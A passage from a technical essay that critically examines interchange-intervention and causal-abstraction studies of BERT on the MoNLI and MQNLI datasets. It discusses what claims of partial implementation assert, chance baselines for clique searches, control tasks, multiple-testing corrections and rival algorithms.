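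Testing a whole tree remained difficult. Zur's tutorial *Nested Hierarchical Structure with MQNLI*, run in 2024, turns the algorithm into a working program and demonstrates a search for one of its nodes inside GPT-2, a small language model. Zur describes searching efficiently for a full alignment with such a nested structure as an open problem. The tutorial is not evidence about how a trained network solves MQNLI, because its GPT-2 had seen only 100 training examples and picked the right answer out of seven only 17% of the time.

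The BiLSTM is also a limited comparison. Its test accuracy was 46.3%, so it had hardly learned the task, and there was little reason to expect the tree's structure inside it. A network that labels MQNLI as well as BERT does but fails the swaps would be a more informative comparison.

### A perfect score without the expected structure

Geiger and colleagues produced such a network in their later paper, while trying to turn BERT's partial match into a complete one. They aligned the node for the verb phrase with its object to BERT's state at the verb of the first sentence. They then trained BERT on the swaps, a method they call interchange intervention training, as they had done with the tiny network for logical "and". They tried this at six layers. From layer 6 onward, both ordinary accuracy and IIA were close to 100%.

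BERT can therefore match the algorithm at this node almost perfectly, so the incomplete match in the earlier study can't be explained by BERT being unable to represent the relation in a form that can be swapped.

As the researchers had expected, training BERT to represent this relation fully let it solve the task. They also trained another BERT network without swapping internal states. Instead, they made extra training examples by putting the verb phrases and objects from one sentence pair into another and using the algorithm to label the new pair. This network also labeled MQNLI perfectly, but its IIA was very low at the locations where the researchers had aligned the relation. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on representing the relation there, though it may have represented it somewhere else.

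## What does a claim of partial implementation assert, and what could refute it?

A failed test refutes only a claim about the location researchers tested, since the network may represent the relation somewhere else. More generally, a failure refutes a claim only if the claim doesn't allow for it, and the word "partially" can allow for several different things.

### Five meanings of "partially"

The table lists five ways in which a match can be incomplete, with an example of each from a network that adds three digits.

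| What is incomplete | Example | 2020 study of negation | 2021 study of quantified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every swap works as long as all the digits are below 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Variables | Swaps of x + y work, but nobody has swapped x + y and z together | Doesn't apply, since INFER has one intermediate variable | Yes |
| Locations | Researchers tested L₁ fully and other locations partly or not at all | Yes | Yes |
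| Swaps | 90% of all swaps give the right sum | No | Only as a supplement |
| Outputs | The network's sum is never off by more than 0.5 | No | No |

The claims in both studies were mainly about subsets of inputs. In the 2020 study, the subsets were the four cliques, with 245 examples between them. In the 2021 study, the largest clique for each node ranged from 5.5% of the 1,000 sampled examples for the subject noun to 38.3% for the object noun phrase.

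Both claims also concern particular locations. In *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, the preprint of the negation study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) pointed out that BERT might represent the relation between the words at locations they had not fully examined. The 2021 search was wider, with dozens of fully tested locations for each node.

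Neither study based its conclusion on an average over swaps. Geiger and colleagues considered counting all the successful pairs in 2021, but preferred cliques because the exact criterion holds in full within a clique, which gives cliques a theoretical basis that a total count lacks. They did map how often impactful swaps succeeded at different locations in BERT. The networks produced labels, which are either right or wrong, so neither study could use a bounded error in the output. Later definitions of approximate abstraction use distances between outputs.

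Researchers can also combine these meanings. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for sets of inputs in which more than 98% of pairs can be swapped successfully, so it allows failures outside the set and a few inside it. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, of which up to 98 could fail. The threshold is below 100% partly because a few failed swaps can otherwise break up a large set that mostly fits.

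The 38.3% figure means that, at the best location the researchers found, BERT's state could stand in for one variable of the natural-logic tree on 383 of the 1,000 examples. It doesn't mean that BERT follows the tree on 38.3% of inputs.

### Why variables need to be tested together

In their 2021 example of the adding network, Geiger and colleagues overlook tests that swap both S₁ (x + y) and w (z) at once. They argue that if all swaps of S₁ alone at L₁ and of w alone at L₂ succeed, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, because there are "no other interventions" to test.

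The conclusion is correct if the output depends only on L₁ and L₂, and neither affects the other. Replacing both then makes the output independent of the base input. The result is the same as using the second source as the base and replacing only L₁, which the separate tests already cover.

The conclusion can be false if the network has another way to compute the output. Suppose a third location, L₃, contains backup copies of x + y and z. The network normally adds the values at L₁ and L₂, but if both differ from their backups, it adds the backups instead. The table shows what happens on the base input (1, 2, 3).

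| Swap | Value at L₁ | Value at L₂ | Backups at L₃ | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 12 | 12 |
| L₂ from (2, 6, 7) | 3 | 7 | 3 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Both of these | 9 | 7 | 3 and 3 | 16 | 6 |
| L₃ from (4, 5, 6) | 3 | 3 | 9 and 6 | 6 | 15 |

This network passes all 1,000,000 tests of S₁ and all 1,000,000 tests of w, but it doesn't implement the algorithm. BERT has many possible routes of this kind, because a vector at one token is only a small part of the model's state in any layer.

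The last row of the table suggests one way to catch the problem. The algorithm has no role for L₃, so changing L₃ should have no effect. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends intervening on the parts that an alignment leaves out to check that they have no effect. It also warns that even perfect IIA does not guarantee causal abstraction in general, because the intermediate variables may still not correspond.

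Another way is to swap several variables at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes tests that include each variable in the swap with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.1 produces mild changes and 0.5 produces far more severe ones, and Asiaee treats results at the two settings as evidence for different claims. With the 14 intermediate variables of the MQNLI tree, a swap would change an average of 1.4 variables at the first setting and 7 at the second. Only 14 of the 16,383 ways to choose at least one of these variables contain a single variable.

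Another gap in the separate results for MQNLI is that they may hold on different inputs. The two largest cliques, for the object noun phrase and for the negation, contain 383 and 214 of the 1,000 examples, so they might not share any. *Bucketing the Good Apples* avoids this by linking two inputs only if their swaps succeed in both directions for every variable in the algorithm. This tests all the variables on the same inputs, though still one variable at a time.

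### The logical form of the 2020 claim

INFER has only one intermediate variable, so the problem of joint swaps doesn't arise for the 2020 claim. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues define what it means for BERT to implement INFER "over a set of examples". We can use that definition to state the claim.

There is a location L, among the 36 candidates, and a set E of MoNLI examples such that:

1. E contains at least k examples.
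2. E contains both values of *lexrel*.
3. INFER(i, with *lexrel* taken from j) = BERT(i, with L taken from j), for every i and j in E.

Exact implementation requires the third condition to hold for all of MoNLI, so a single failed swap refutes it. The partial claim is that some suitable set E exists, so a failed swap shows only that the two examples can't both belong to E. Refuting the partial claim would require showing that no suitable set exists at any of the 36 locations.

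If the claim doesn't specify k, one successful set of two examples, one with "forward" and one with "reverse", is enough to make it true. Such a set gives four ordered pairs, but in two of them the base and source are the same example, so only the other two swap in anything different. MoNLI's 1,339 examples of each relation make about 1.8 million such sets at each location. The claim would be false only if every set failed at every location.

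Almost any competent classifier would pass, even without a separate representation of *lexrel*. BERT classifiers usually take their answer from the opening marker in the last row, which is one of the 36 candidate locations, so swapping the state there transfers the source's answer. If neither example contains "not", INFER also predicts the source's answer. Any two such examples with different labels would therefore satisfy the claim if the network labels them correctly.

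Choosing a large k doesn't fully solve this problem. MoNLI has 1,476 examples without "not", and the same argument applies to all of those that the network labels correctly. A demanding version of the claim would also require E to contain examples with and without "not" for each relation.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, explain why claims of existence are weak, using the example of units that respond selectively to a feature such as curves. The claim that such units are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. Predicting that researchers will find some is testable but weak, because it provides no baseline and doesn't consider other reasons the units might exist. A better prediction is that removing the units will reduce accuracy. In their strongest version, the size of the reduction depends on how selective the units are, and the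 experiment also tests a competing hypothesis.

By this standard, the third condition of the 2020 claim is quite strong, since it specifies the exact output for every swap. The words "there is a set" remove much of that strength, because any set that passes will do. Finding one match also wouldn't show that it is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in experiments that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match several parts of it.

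The problem also affects recent work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the field's hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable and argues that many current interpretations are not falsifiable enough.

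### What would have counted as a failure?

The partial claim becomes refutable once the researchers fix k, the location and the search procedure in advance. For instance, they could have predicted that their greedy search would find a clique of at least 50 among 1,000 new examples, using the hypothesis word in row 3 and a fixed minimum number of impactful links. The prediction would then have been refuted if the largest clique the search found had only 49 examples.

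This would refute only a claim about what the search finds, since the search might have missed a larger clique. But there is sometimes a simple proof that no larger clique exists. Every member of a clique of k examples has at least k − 1 links, so one can repeatedly delete any example with fewer links than that. If no examples remain, there is no clique of k examples at that location.

In 2020, the researchers didn't set a value of k before the search, and they kept the best results from several attempts. Without that target, it is hard to say whether 98 examples is a success, because it would have passed a target of 50 but missed one of 100.

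Geiger and colleagues also wrote that their results "are not evidence that BERT fails" on a larger subset. This is correct, given the limits of their search, but it makes the evidence one-sided. A clique of 98 supports the claim, but a clique of 30 would have supported it too, and they could still have said that a larger one might exist.

Their swaps did refute the stronger claim that the location at row 3 plays the role of *lexrel* across all of MoNLI. If BERT had followed INFER there on the whole dataset, every example would have been linked to every other, and the search would have returned all 2,678. The refutation holds however good or bad the search for cliques was.

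### Finding and confirming a subset with the same swaps

BERT gave the predicted output on all 9,604 ordered pairs in the largest clique. The search deletes examples until no failures remain, so this 100% success rate was guaranteed. The evidence comes instead from the clique's size and contents.

A separate test would use new examples. Geiger and colleagues said in 2021 that their explanation of BERT was valid only on the subset of examples where the match held. But they identified this subset by running the swaps and gave no rule for recognizing its members. If someone writes a new MQNLI sentence pair, we can't tell from the explanation whether BERT will process it by computing the relation between the object noun phrases. We would have to run more swaps to find out, and if they failed, we could simply conclude that the new pair was outside the subset.

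Researchers can search for interesting inputs without changing the claim in this way. Asiaee first fixes the population of inputs and swaps that the claim is about. Researchers may then sample swaps that seem likely to fail more heavily, as long as they correct for the oversampling. If they sample one kind of swap twice as often as it occurs in the population, each result of that kind counts half as much in the average. The clique search has no such correction, because it discards the failures and makes a claim about the inputs that remain.

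Testing an average on new inputs would also take fairly little computation. Asiaee gives a standard formula for the number of random swaps, n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate lies outside it. A margin of five percentage points and a risk of 5% require 738 swaps, compared with about 7 million in the 2020 experiment. Researchers must choose the number beforehand, because the guarantee no longer holds if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good. If they want to check as they go, Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid whenever they stop.

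### The case for the early claims

Despite these criticisms, the early results are informative, because the tests could have found only small cliques at every node. In the 2021 study, this happened with the BiLSTM, whose largest cliques contained between 0.4% and 2.5% of the sample. BERT's largest clique was bigger at every node. The BiLSTM had barely learned the task, but its results still show that the search doesn't find large cliques in every network. The study also tested slightly altered versions of the algorithm for the object noun phrase, and each gave a smaller clique than the original.

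The narrow range of words in the largest clique of 2020 is better evidence of real structure than the perfect success rate, because the search used only the outcomes of swaps, not the meanings of words, and so didn't select for this pattern. But the researchers noticed the pattern afterward, and it doesn't show that the structure is INFER.

One could also reasonably argue that a degree of implementation is an estimate, like a measurement of someone's height, and that asking what would refute it is a mistake. Geiger and colleagues framed their 2021 analysis this way, asking "how widely" the match holds. But an estimate needs a defined population and a margin of error, and it should account for how the researchers selected the result. On digit-recognition networks and GPT-2, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support once he included the uncertainty.

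The 38.3% figure describes the largest clique in this sample, and we can't read it as the share of all MQNLI inputs on which BERT uses the variable. A new example can join a clique only if it swaps successfully with every current member, so joining gets harder as the clique grows. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the largest clique might have contained much less than 38.3% of them.

The authors also acknowledged the limits of their method in 2020, and the published version's more careful wording fits the evidence better than the preprint's. But because they had set no threshold, nobody could say whether the original claim had failed or they had only become more cautious. For this reason, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed, and researchers can't replace it with a weaker one without saying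 so.

### A claim that takes a risk

The 2020 claim would be easier to refute if it specified in advance which inputs fit. For instance, researchers might predict that BERT follows INFER at row 3 whenever both differing words are names of animals. They would write new examples that satisfy this rule, covering both relations with and without "not", and predict that at least 95% of the swaps among them will succeed. They should also test examples that don't satisfy the rule. If swaps succeed equally often among those examples, the rule has not identified where the algorithm applies.

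Such a rule could start from the 13 hyponyms in the largest clique, but the words alone are probably not enough. MoNLI averages about 39 examples per hyponym, so 13 typical hyponyms would have roughly 500 examples. The clique contains only 98. If those hyponyms are typical, the clique leaves out many examples with the same words, and a good rule would have to account for their exclusion.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* comes close to this kind of test. It uses swaps to sort a sample of inputs into those that fit the algorithm and those that don't, then trains a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between the groups reflects the network's behavior rather than an accident of the sample.

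One example is a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two parts of the input. The network was right on 99.7% of test inputs. At one location in the network, swaps intended to transfer the final answer succeeded about 78% of the time. The inputs that fit the formula's algorithm were mostly ones where "A and B" was false. Two classifiers could predict whether a new input would fit, one from the truth values of A, B and C and the other from features of the network's internal state.

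However, when "A and B" is false, the whole formula equals C, so a location that tracks only C would pass the tests for the full answer on these inputs. The same problem arises for INFER on examples without "not", where it only returns *lexrel*. A rule can correctly predict where the swaps will succeed and still select only the inputs on which the algorithm reduces to a simpler one.

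## How much agreement would chance produce?

The largest clique in the 2020 study had 98 examples. To judge that number, we need to know how large a clique the same search would find in a network that doesn't compute *lexrel* at all. Geiger and colleagues gave one estimate, using a random graph.

### The random graph

They imagined a graph with 2,678 points, one for each MoNLI example, in which a coin toss decides whether any two points have a line between them. Three points have three possible lines, so they form a clique with probability 1/8. In general, k points have k(k − 1)/2 possible lines, and the probability that all of them exist is 2 to the power of −k(k − 1)/2. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n, the expected number of cliques of size k is

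C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k − 1)/2).

For 2,678 points, this gives:

| Size of clique | Possible lines | Expected number of cliques |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 136 | 575 |
| 18 | 153 | 0.65 |
| 19 | 171 | 0.00035 |
| 20 | 190 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 21 | 210 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The probability that at least one clique of a given size exists is at most the expected number of cliques of that size. These values agree with the paper's statement that the expected number is below 10⁻⁸ for cliques with more than 20 members. The exponent in the formula has to be negative, but at least one online copy of the paper omits the minus sign. Without it, the expected number of cliques with 21 members would have 116 digits.

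The coin toss overestimates how much agreement chance would produce. A line requires success in both directions, so if each swap succeeded half the time, independently of the others, a line would exist with probability 0.25. We would then expect about four cliques of 10 examples and only 0.001 cliques of 11. Even if each line existed with probability 0.5, the expected number of cliques of 98 would be about 10⁻¹²⁵⁰. Counting all 36 such graphs, one per location, makes no practical difference.

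This rules out the possibility that a swap at row 3 makes BERT's output random. But a swap at a location that plays no part in the computation would leave the output unchanged rather than randomize it.

### What an inert location would produce

Suppose a location is inert and the network labels every example correctly. INFER predicts no change whenever the base and the source have the same value of *lexrel*, as they do in exactly half of MoNLI's ordered pairs. Half of the swaps at the inert location therefore agree with INFER, the same share as with random outputs.

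The difference is in how the successes are arranged. An inert location connects all the examples that share a relation, forming two cliques of 1,339 examples each. Each is almost 14 times the size of the largest clique found in BERT.

There are also cases between these two extremes. Suppose that each swap has a small, fixed chance of reversing the output, whatever the source. If that chance is 5%, two examples with the same *lexrel* have a line between them with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. The same formula, applied to the 1,339 examples with each value, gives the size of the largest clique we would expect to find somewhere in the graph:

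| Chance that a swap reverses the output | Largest clique we would expect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 75 |
| 3% | 112 |
| 0% | 1,339 |

A clique of 98 is therefore either practically impossible or quite ordinary, depending on what we assume a swap does in a network without *lexrel*, so we can learn very little from its size alone.

The requirement that a clique contain at least one impactful swap excludes all the large cliques in the table. Adding one "reverse" example to a clique of 75 "forward" ones would require 150 reversals, each with a probability of 5%.

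The requirement also excludes fully inert locations, with one trivial exception. If the network mislabels two examples with opposite relations, INFER's prediction after the swap is the wrong label the network was already giving. The two examples then form a clique, but no third example can join them.

### How little one impactful swap adds

One impactful swap is still a weak requirement. If 97 of the 98 examples had the same *lexrel*, only 194 of the 9,604 swaps would be impactful, and an inert location would give the right answer on the other 9,410.

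A single odd example could produce such a clique. Its label would have to change whenever another state replaced its state, and its state would have to reverse the label of any example that received it. Even at a location where swapping states otherwise had no effect, this one example could form a clique with all 1,339 examples of the opposite relation. Doan and colleagues found states that reverse almost any answer in newer language models when the source sentences described different events.

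One odd example is no longer enough if the clique must contain several examples of each relation. Two odd examples would have to reverse the labels of all the other examples but not each other's, which is much closer to what INFER requires. A minimum number of examples for each value of *lexrel* would therefore have been a better criterion than a minimum number of impactful swaps.

Even that minimum applied only to the first stage of the search, and the second stage could remove most of the impactful links. The paper's report of "many" impactful pairs in each clique is therefore more important evidence than the sizes of the cliques, though exact counts would have been more useful.

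An easier solution for an average over swaps is to report impactful swaps and other swaps separately. The table shows the success rates we would see on MoNLI if the network labeled every example correctly.

| Effect of replacing the state | All swaps | Impactful swaps | Other swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Output always reverses | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Output becomes random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
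| Output follows *lexrel* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows can be distinguished by the two separate rates but not by the overall rate. When Geiger and colleagues mapped success rates across BERT's locations in 2021, they counted only impactful swaps, meaning those that should change the label. This correctly gives an inert location a score of zero, but it doesn't penalize a location where replacing the state always disrupts the output. MQNLI has three labels, so a location where every swap changed the label to one of the other two at random would succeed on half of the impactful swaps.

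### Chance levels that researchers have measured

Later studies measured chance levels instead of deriving them. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two others. It used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the network's state and swaps only some of the rotated directions. For one candidate algorithm, which checks the lower and upper limits separately, IIA at one location was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one.

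For two other candidate algorithms, a random rotation gave an IIA of about 0.60. The baseline was higher because it depends on how often a swap should change the answer under each algorithm. The best scores for these two algorithms were 0.70 and 0.72, only about 0.10 and 0.12 above the baseline.

Wu and colleagues colored their maps on a scale that runs from the random-rotation score to Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which was 0.85. On such a scale, 0.72 becomes (0.72 − 0.60) ÷ (0.85 − 0.60), or 0.48. The first algorithm's score of 0.83 becomes 0.94.

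Chance levels differ even more between tasks. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports IIA on MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate an algorithm's variables in language models. The random baseline, averaged over layers, ranges from 7% to 33% across tasks.

A random baseline can also be very high. Asiaee took a digit-recognition network with 512 units in its second hidden layer and built simplified versions that kept only 256 of them. In one test, each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being part of the swap. The versions built by the two best methods agreed with the original on 98.4% and 99.0% of swaps, but a version that kept 256 units at random agreed on 95.4%. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the random version scored 52.1% and the other two scored 55.9% and 68.9%. A score of 95%, which is no better than a random choice in the first test, could thus be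 excellent in the second.

The 2020 and 2021 studies swapped whole vectors, so random rotations would not have given them a useful baseline. Rotating two vectors, exchanging all of their coordinates and rotating back gives the same result as an ordinary swap. For whole-vector swaps, the corresponding baseline is a set of random locations, including some where the variable is unlikely to be. Wu and colleagues used this kind of control when they ran their search on the token just before the first digit of the price, where they expected to find nothing.

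Another control keeps the location but replaces the state there with a meaningless one. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which studies when a language model can stop reasoning, compares each targeted intervention with matched random ones. If the random interventions substantially change the outcome, the method rejects the internal state being tested, even if the targeted intervention has a much larger effect. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the random sets have as many features as the chosen set and the same distribution over layers, so that only the concept they represent differs. On MoNLI, a similar control could insert random vectors of typical length at row 3. If these often reversed BERT's answer, we should give less weight to the impactful swaps that succeeded.

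### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "brain activity" that appeared to track the emotions in them. They had tested very many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks need a similar check, in which researchers run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and see whether the analysis still finds something.

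The paper turns this into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized networks and count how many score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

One experiment in the paper used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the difference between them and probes trained on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since a probe can often tell a word's part of speech from the word's initial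 vector alone, but the probes' success there is not evidence of anything BERT learned.

Swap experiments can also give high scores on untrained networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, applied it to random networks that were right only half the time on an equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search through. More flexible methods can reach perfect scores on untrained networks.

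Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a randomly initialized network with the architecture of LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was made from. IIA varied by token from 0% to 69%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. DAS had found directions that pushed the output toward "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The score fell to 0% when the researchers changed the inputs or instructions, and also on another network with different random weights. On Alpaca itself, most of these changes lowered the best score by only a few points.

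A low score on an untrained network is less informative because such a network usually can't do the task, so its outputs differ from the algorithm's even before anyone swaps anything. The 2021 study used BERT without fine-tuning as a baseline, which has the same limitation. To isolate the effect of the variable, we need a control that keeps the trained network and changes the hypothesis.

### Shuffling the variable's values

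Both early studies used control tasks for their probes. In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it succeeds, its accuracy on the real labels may come from its ability to memorize. The 2020 study assigned labels to the examples at random, while the 2021 study assigned relations at random to types of node in the tree. Neither study used a control task for its swaps.

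*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested several methods of finding a direction in a language model's state that controls a grammatical choice, such as "he" or "she". It measured how far replacing the state's value along that direction with the value from another input shifted the log odds toward that input's answer. In the control task, the method had to make the model produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she", answers for which the model should have no existing mechanism.

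In a model with one billion parameters, DAS scored 10.74 on the real tasks, directions from ordinary probes scored 3.66, and a random direction scored 0.03. After Arora and colleagues subtracted the effects on the control task, DAS fell to 3.34, while the probes rose to 4.24. Much of DAS's advantage came from its ability to produce whatever answer the researchers trained it to produce.

The 2020 search didn't learn directions, so it had less freedom than DAS. But it did choose examples, and a control could have measured how much that choice contributed. We can design one for MoNLI as follows:

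1. Give each example a random value, "forward" or "reverse", in place of its real *lexrel*.
2. Let the control algorithm look up, for each example, whether it has to reverse that value to give the correct label.
3. Predict that a swap reverses the output if the random values of the two examples differ, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

This algorithm labels all of MoNLI correctly, but its variable has no meaning. The researchers could test it without running BERT again, because they already had the result of every swap at row 3. They would only have to draw a new graph from those results and search it for cliques. They could do this 100 times and apply the p-value formula to the clique sizes.

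Even so, the largest control clique would have at least 49 examples. We can divide the real clique of 98 into examples whose random value equals their *lexrel* and examples whose random value doesn't. Within the first group, two random values differ exactly when the two relations differ, so the control algorithm's predictions are all correct. The same is true within the second group, where every random value is the opposite of the real one. Both groups are therefore cliques for the control algorithm, and the larger one contains at least half of the 98 examples.

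So even if BERT followed INFER perfectly on the 98 examples, a meaningless variable would match it on about half of them. Controls that stayed near 50 would support the claim that the clique reflects *lexrel*, but if they often reached 98, that would suggest the search can find a clique that large for almost any way of dividing the examples in two. Without this experiment, we don't know which is closer to the truth.

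A stricter version of the control would give the same random value to all examples with the same two words in the same order. BERT may treat such examples alike simply because the words are the same, and this version would preserve any agreement that results.

### Choosing the best location

Searching many locations and reporting the best one also raises the score. Suppose 36 locations all have a true success rate of 50%, and we test each with 100 random swaps. The best will typically score about 61% by luck, or about 53% with 1,000 swaps each.

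In one setting in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, for example, the random baseline's IIA averaged 7% across layers but was 18% at the best layer. In another, the average was 16% and the best layer reached 31%. A method's best-layer result should therefore be compared with the random baseline's best layer, not its average.

Both early studies reported results from the most promising of many locations. In the 2021 study, the researchers also chose from more kinds of location in BERT than in the BiLSTM, because they included BERT's opening marker and the separators between sentences. This may have widened the gap between the two networks, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

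The simplest remedy is to choose the location with one set of examples and measure its score with another. Arora and colleagues did this in 2024, using 400 examples to find a direction and 100 others to test it. The 2020 study could have used half of MoNLI to choose row 3 and then searched for cliques only in the other half.

If there are too few examples to split, researchers can widen the margin of error. Asiaee describes the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of candidates. For a margin of five percentage points and a total risk of 5%, a single location needs 738 random swaps. With 36 locations, the accepted risk for each falls to about 0.14%, so each needs 1,455 swaps, or about 52,000 in total.

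These corrections are standard in statistics but not yet in the study of neural networks, where researchers may screen thousands of units. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists methods for multiple testing among the contributions statisticians could still make to the field.

### A million swaps from 1,000 examples

IIA is an estimate from a sample, even at a location fixed in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers typically report it as a single number without a margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single numbers can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

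Rearranging the formula for the number of swaps gives the margin of error for n random swaps:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n).

With δ = 0.05, a million swaps would give a margin of 0.14 percentage points, but the formula assumes that the swaps are independent. The 2021 study's success rates may be less precise than that because its million swaps at each location used only 1,000 examples. Each example was the base in 1,000 swaps and the source in another 1,000, so one example with an unusual state can affect all of those swaps at once.

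For instance, suppose that 10% of all MQNLI examples make every swap fail when used as the source, and that all other swaps succeed. The true IIA is then 90%. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, usually between 8% and 12% will be bad sources, so the measured IIA will usually be between 88% and 92%. Swapping each source into 1,000 bases doesn't narrow this range, because a bad source fails every time. If the million swaps were independent, the range would be about 30 times narrower.

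A cautious approach is to count only swaps that share no examples. A sample of 1,000 examples contains 500 such pairs, which gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points. The average over all million swaps is at least as reliable, and often more so, but how much more depends on how strongly results vary from one example to another. Researchers can estimate the average's reliability without new swaps by resampling the examples, not the pairs, and recalculating the average each time.

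When swaps take little compute, it is better to draw a new base and source for each one. Asiaee also provides adaptive intervals, which become narrower when the results vary little. Showing that one simplified digit network agreed with the original on at least 90% of swaps took 1,141 swaps with the simpler kind of interval and 64 with the adaptive kind. In a comparison of two methods, the estimated difference was 3.3 percentage points. The simpler interval had a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been due to chance. The adaptive interval had a margin of 1.6 points, which was small enough to show that one method was better.

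These intervals can't correct a poor choice of baseline. With enough swaps, we could show that an inert location on MoNLI scores 50% to within a tenth of a point. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score reliably from knowing whether it captures the mechanism.

The intervals also apply only to averages, so they can't provide a margin of error for the largest clique. Researchers could still measure how stable its size is for the object noun phrase in the 2021 study. They could repeatedly split the 1,000 examples into random halves, choose the best location using one half, and search for the largest clique at that location in the second half. If the clique's share of that second half varied widely, or was usually well below 38.3%, the published figure would depend heavily on the particular sample or the choice of location.

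## Which other algorithms would pass the same tests?

We can use shuffled labels and untrained networks to estimate how much agreement to expect from a location that carries nothing meaningful. But the vector at row 3 might carry something meaningful other than *lexrel*. The clique of 98 examples supports INFER only if other plausible algorithms would have failed on those examples.

### Three simple rivals to INFER

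The label of a MoNLI example depends only on the relation between the two differing words and on whether the sentences contain "not". Suppose a network labels every example correctly, and one location carries a single piece of information, which the rest of the network combines with information from the base. The table shows how a swap at that location would affect the output, depending on how the base and the source differ.

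| Base and source differ in | Location carries *lexrel* (INFER) | Location carries the final answer | Location carries "not" | Location carries nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Relation only | Reverses | Reverses | Stays | Stays |
| "Not" only | Stays | Reverses | Reverses | Stays |
| Both properties | Reverses | Stays | Reverses | Stays |

Each of the rivals agrees with INFER on two of the four rows, which is enough to produce enormous cliques.

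We have seen that a location carrying the final answer agrees with INFER when both examples contain "not" or neither does. All 1,476 examples without "not" would therefore form one clique, and all 1,202 with "not" would form another. Each clique would contain both relations and hundreds of thousands of impactful swaps, even though the location doesn't store *lexrel*.

If the location encodes only whether "not" is present, a swap agrees with INFER whenever the two examples have the same label. The 1,339 examples labeled "entailment" would form one clique and the 1,339 labeled "neutral" another. Each clique would include both relations, and sentences with and without "not".

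Separate success rates for impactful swaps and other swaps expose an inert location, but they don't help here. Both rates would be about 50% for either rival, just as if the swap had made the output random. We need a separate rate for each row of the table.

The earlier example, which put the state from the pug sentences into the run on the tree sentences, belongs in the last row. A location that carries the final answer would fail this test, but one that carries only "not" would pass. This is because removing "not" from the base leaves "this tree" and "this elm", whose label is "neutral", and INFER predicts the same label.

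At least one of the 36 candidate locations, the opening marker in row 12, probably carries the final answer, so its graph should contain two cliques of more than 1,000 examples each. Geiger and colleagues chose row 3 because its partly built graph showed "the most clustering". They don't define clustering, and it is unclear why row 12 didn't rank higher. A search for the largest clique with an impactful swap should have chosen row 12, where the match with INFER gives no information about *lexrel*.

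### How many of the 98 examples contain "not"?

BERT can't store only the final answer at row 3 for every example, because the largest clique there would then have over 1,000 members. But the 2020 claim concerns only subsets of the examples, so a rival algorithm has to fit only those subsets. BERT might store the final answer at row 3 for some examples and something else for others. The probes don't rule this out, since they could read the final answer as well as *lexrel* from that location.

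To test the rivals on the largest clique, we would need to know how many of its 98 examples contain "not". Geiger and colleagues don't report this number. Their appendix shows the 98 word pairs without the sentences they came from, and the released data files don't mark which examples belonged to a clique.

A location that carries the final answer would pass all 9,604 swaps if none of the 98 sentences contains "not". If 30 of them do, it would fail the 4,080 swaps that combine a sentence containing "not" with one that doesn't.

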